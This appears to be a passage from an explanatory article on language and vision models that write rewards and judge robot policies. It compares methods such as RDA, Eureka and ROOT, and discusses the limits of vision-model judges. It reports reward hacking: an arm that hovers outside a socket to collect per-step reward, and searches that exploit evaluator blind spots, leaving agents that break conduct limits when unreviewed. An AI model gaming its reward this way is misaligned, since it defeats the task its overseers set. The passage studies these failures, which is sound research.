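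$$r_{\text{push}} = r_{\text{speed}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

Here $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure how well each hand is placed, from 0 to 1. In the original sum, moving the box quickly could make up for poor hand contact. With the product, this term is zero unless both hands are in place, much like the rule in MiRL that rewards only clean successes. RDA could still have lost the benefit if other terms, such as the one for getting the box closer to the target, had continued to reward leaning. Over five rounds, the robot's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, and it still delivered the package.

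The written rewards could also give a robot more reward for delaying than for finishing. In a task where a robot arm plugs in a charger, one of RDA's first rewards gave up to 6.8 per step for gripping the charger and holding it in the right position, plus 8 for success. If success ends the episode, the arm earns more by hovering outside the socket for a few more steps than by plugging the charger in. An arm trained on a similar reward did hover there until time ran out. The vision model's description of the problem was correct, and RDA added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre.

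On four humanoid tasks, policies trained with RDA had an average rating of 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people. RDA's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. The ratings came from a different vision model, so they don't show whether people would have seen the same improvement. RDA also had information it would lack in a job with no task metric. The simulator code it read included the condition for success, and the rewards it wrote gave a large bonus for meeting it.

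### What a vision model misses

A video can look right when the movement is wrong. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, trained a simulated robot dog to trot, a gait in which diagonally opposite legs move together. They had three vision models rate the result out of 5, and also calculated a score from the simulator's data:

| Reward-writing method | Vision models' rating | Score from simulator data |
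|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |

The simulator score multiplies measures of survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a policy that fails at only one of them can score near zero. The policy rated 4.61 may have trotted well but at the wrong speed. Even so, its rating was very close to those of policies that did the whole task, and Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings can't show that coordination is correct without other measurements.

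The BIRD researchers found that their vision model was least accurate on the best policies. For policies with high benchmark scores, its ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such ratings therefore gets weaker guidance as its policies improve. In some recordings, the camera angle hid the outcome. The vision model scored them anyway, and the researchers noticed the problem only when people looked at the clips.

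Giving the judge measurements as well as video helps. In the Gran Turismo experiment, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts on 63% of comparisons when it had only video, and on 74% when it also had data such as each car's position and speed. The experts agreed with one another on 79%. For the scratching robot, the most useful addition would have been a reading of the contact force.

### From the reward to the evaluator

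Automation takes over much of the trial and error in choosing weights, but the evaluator then has to choose between competing aims. When GPT-4.1 compared a fast racing agent that bumped other cars with a slower, cleaner one, it had to weigh collisions against finishing places, guided only by the instruction about winning and sportsmanship. No person had set that trade-off, and it could not be read from a table of weights. When no person commented on the results, seven of the ten final agents exceeded the conduct limits.

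A trade-off is still easier to state in the evaluator than in the reward. The evaluator scores whole episodes, so the designer doesn't have to work out how small terms add up over hundreds of steps. It also doesn't have to guide early training, so it can include a penalty that would make an untrained agent stand still, while the language model writes a gentler reward for training.

But the search will favour any behaviour that the evaluator wrongly rates as good, and a more effective search will find more of it. The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective.

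The designer could add a force limit for the scratching robot, and an international standard for robots that work alongside people already lists suitable values. Natural movement has no such threshold, so someone would have to decide how much speed or reliability to give up for it, and the two BIRD raters often disagreed about which movements were natural.
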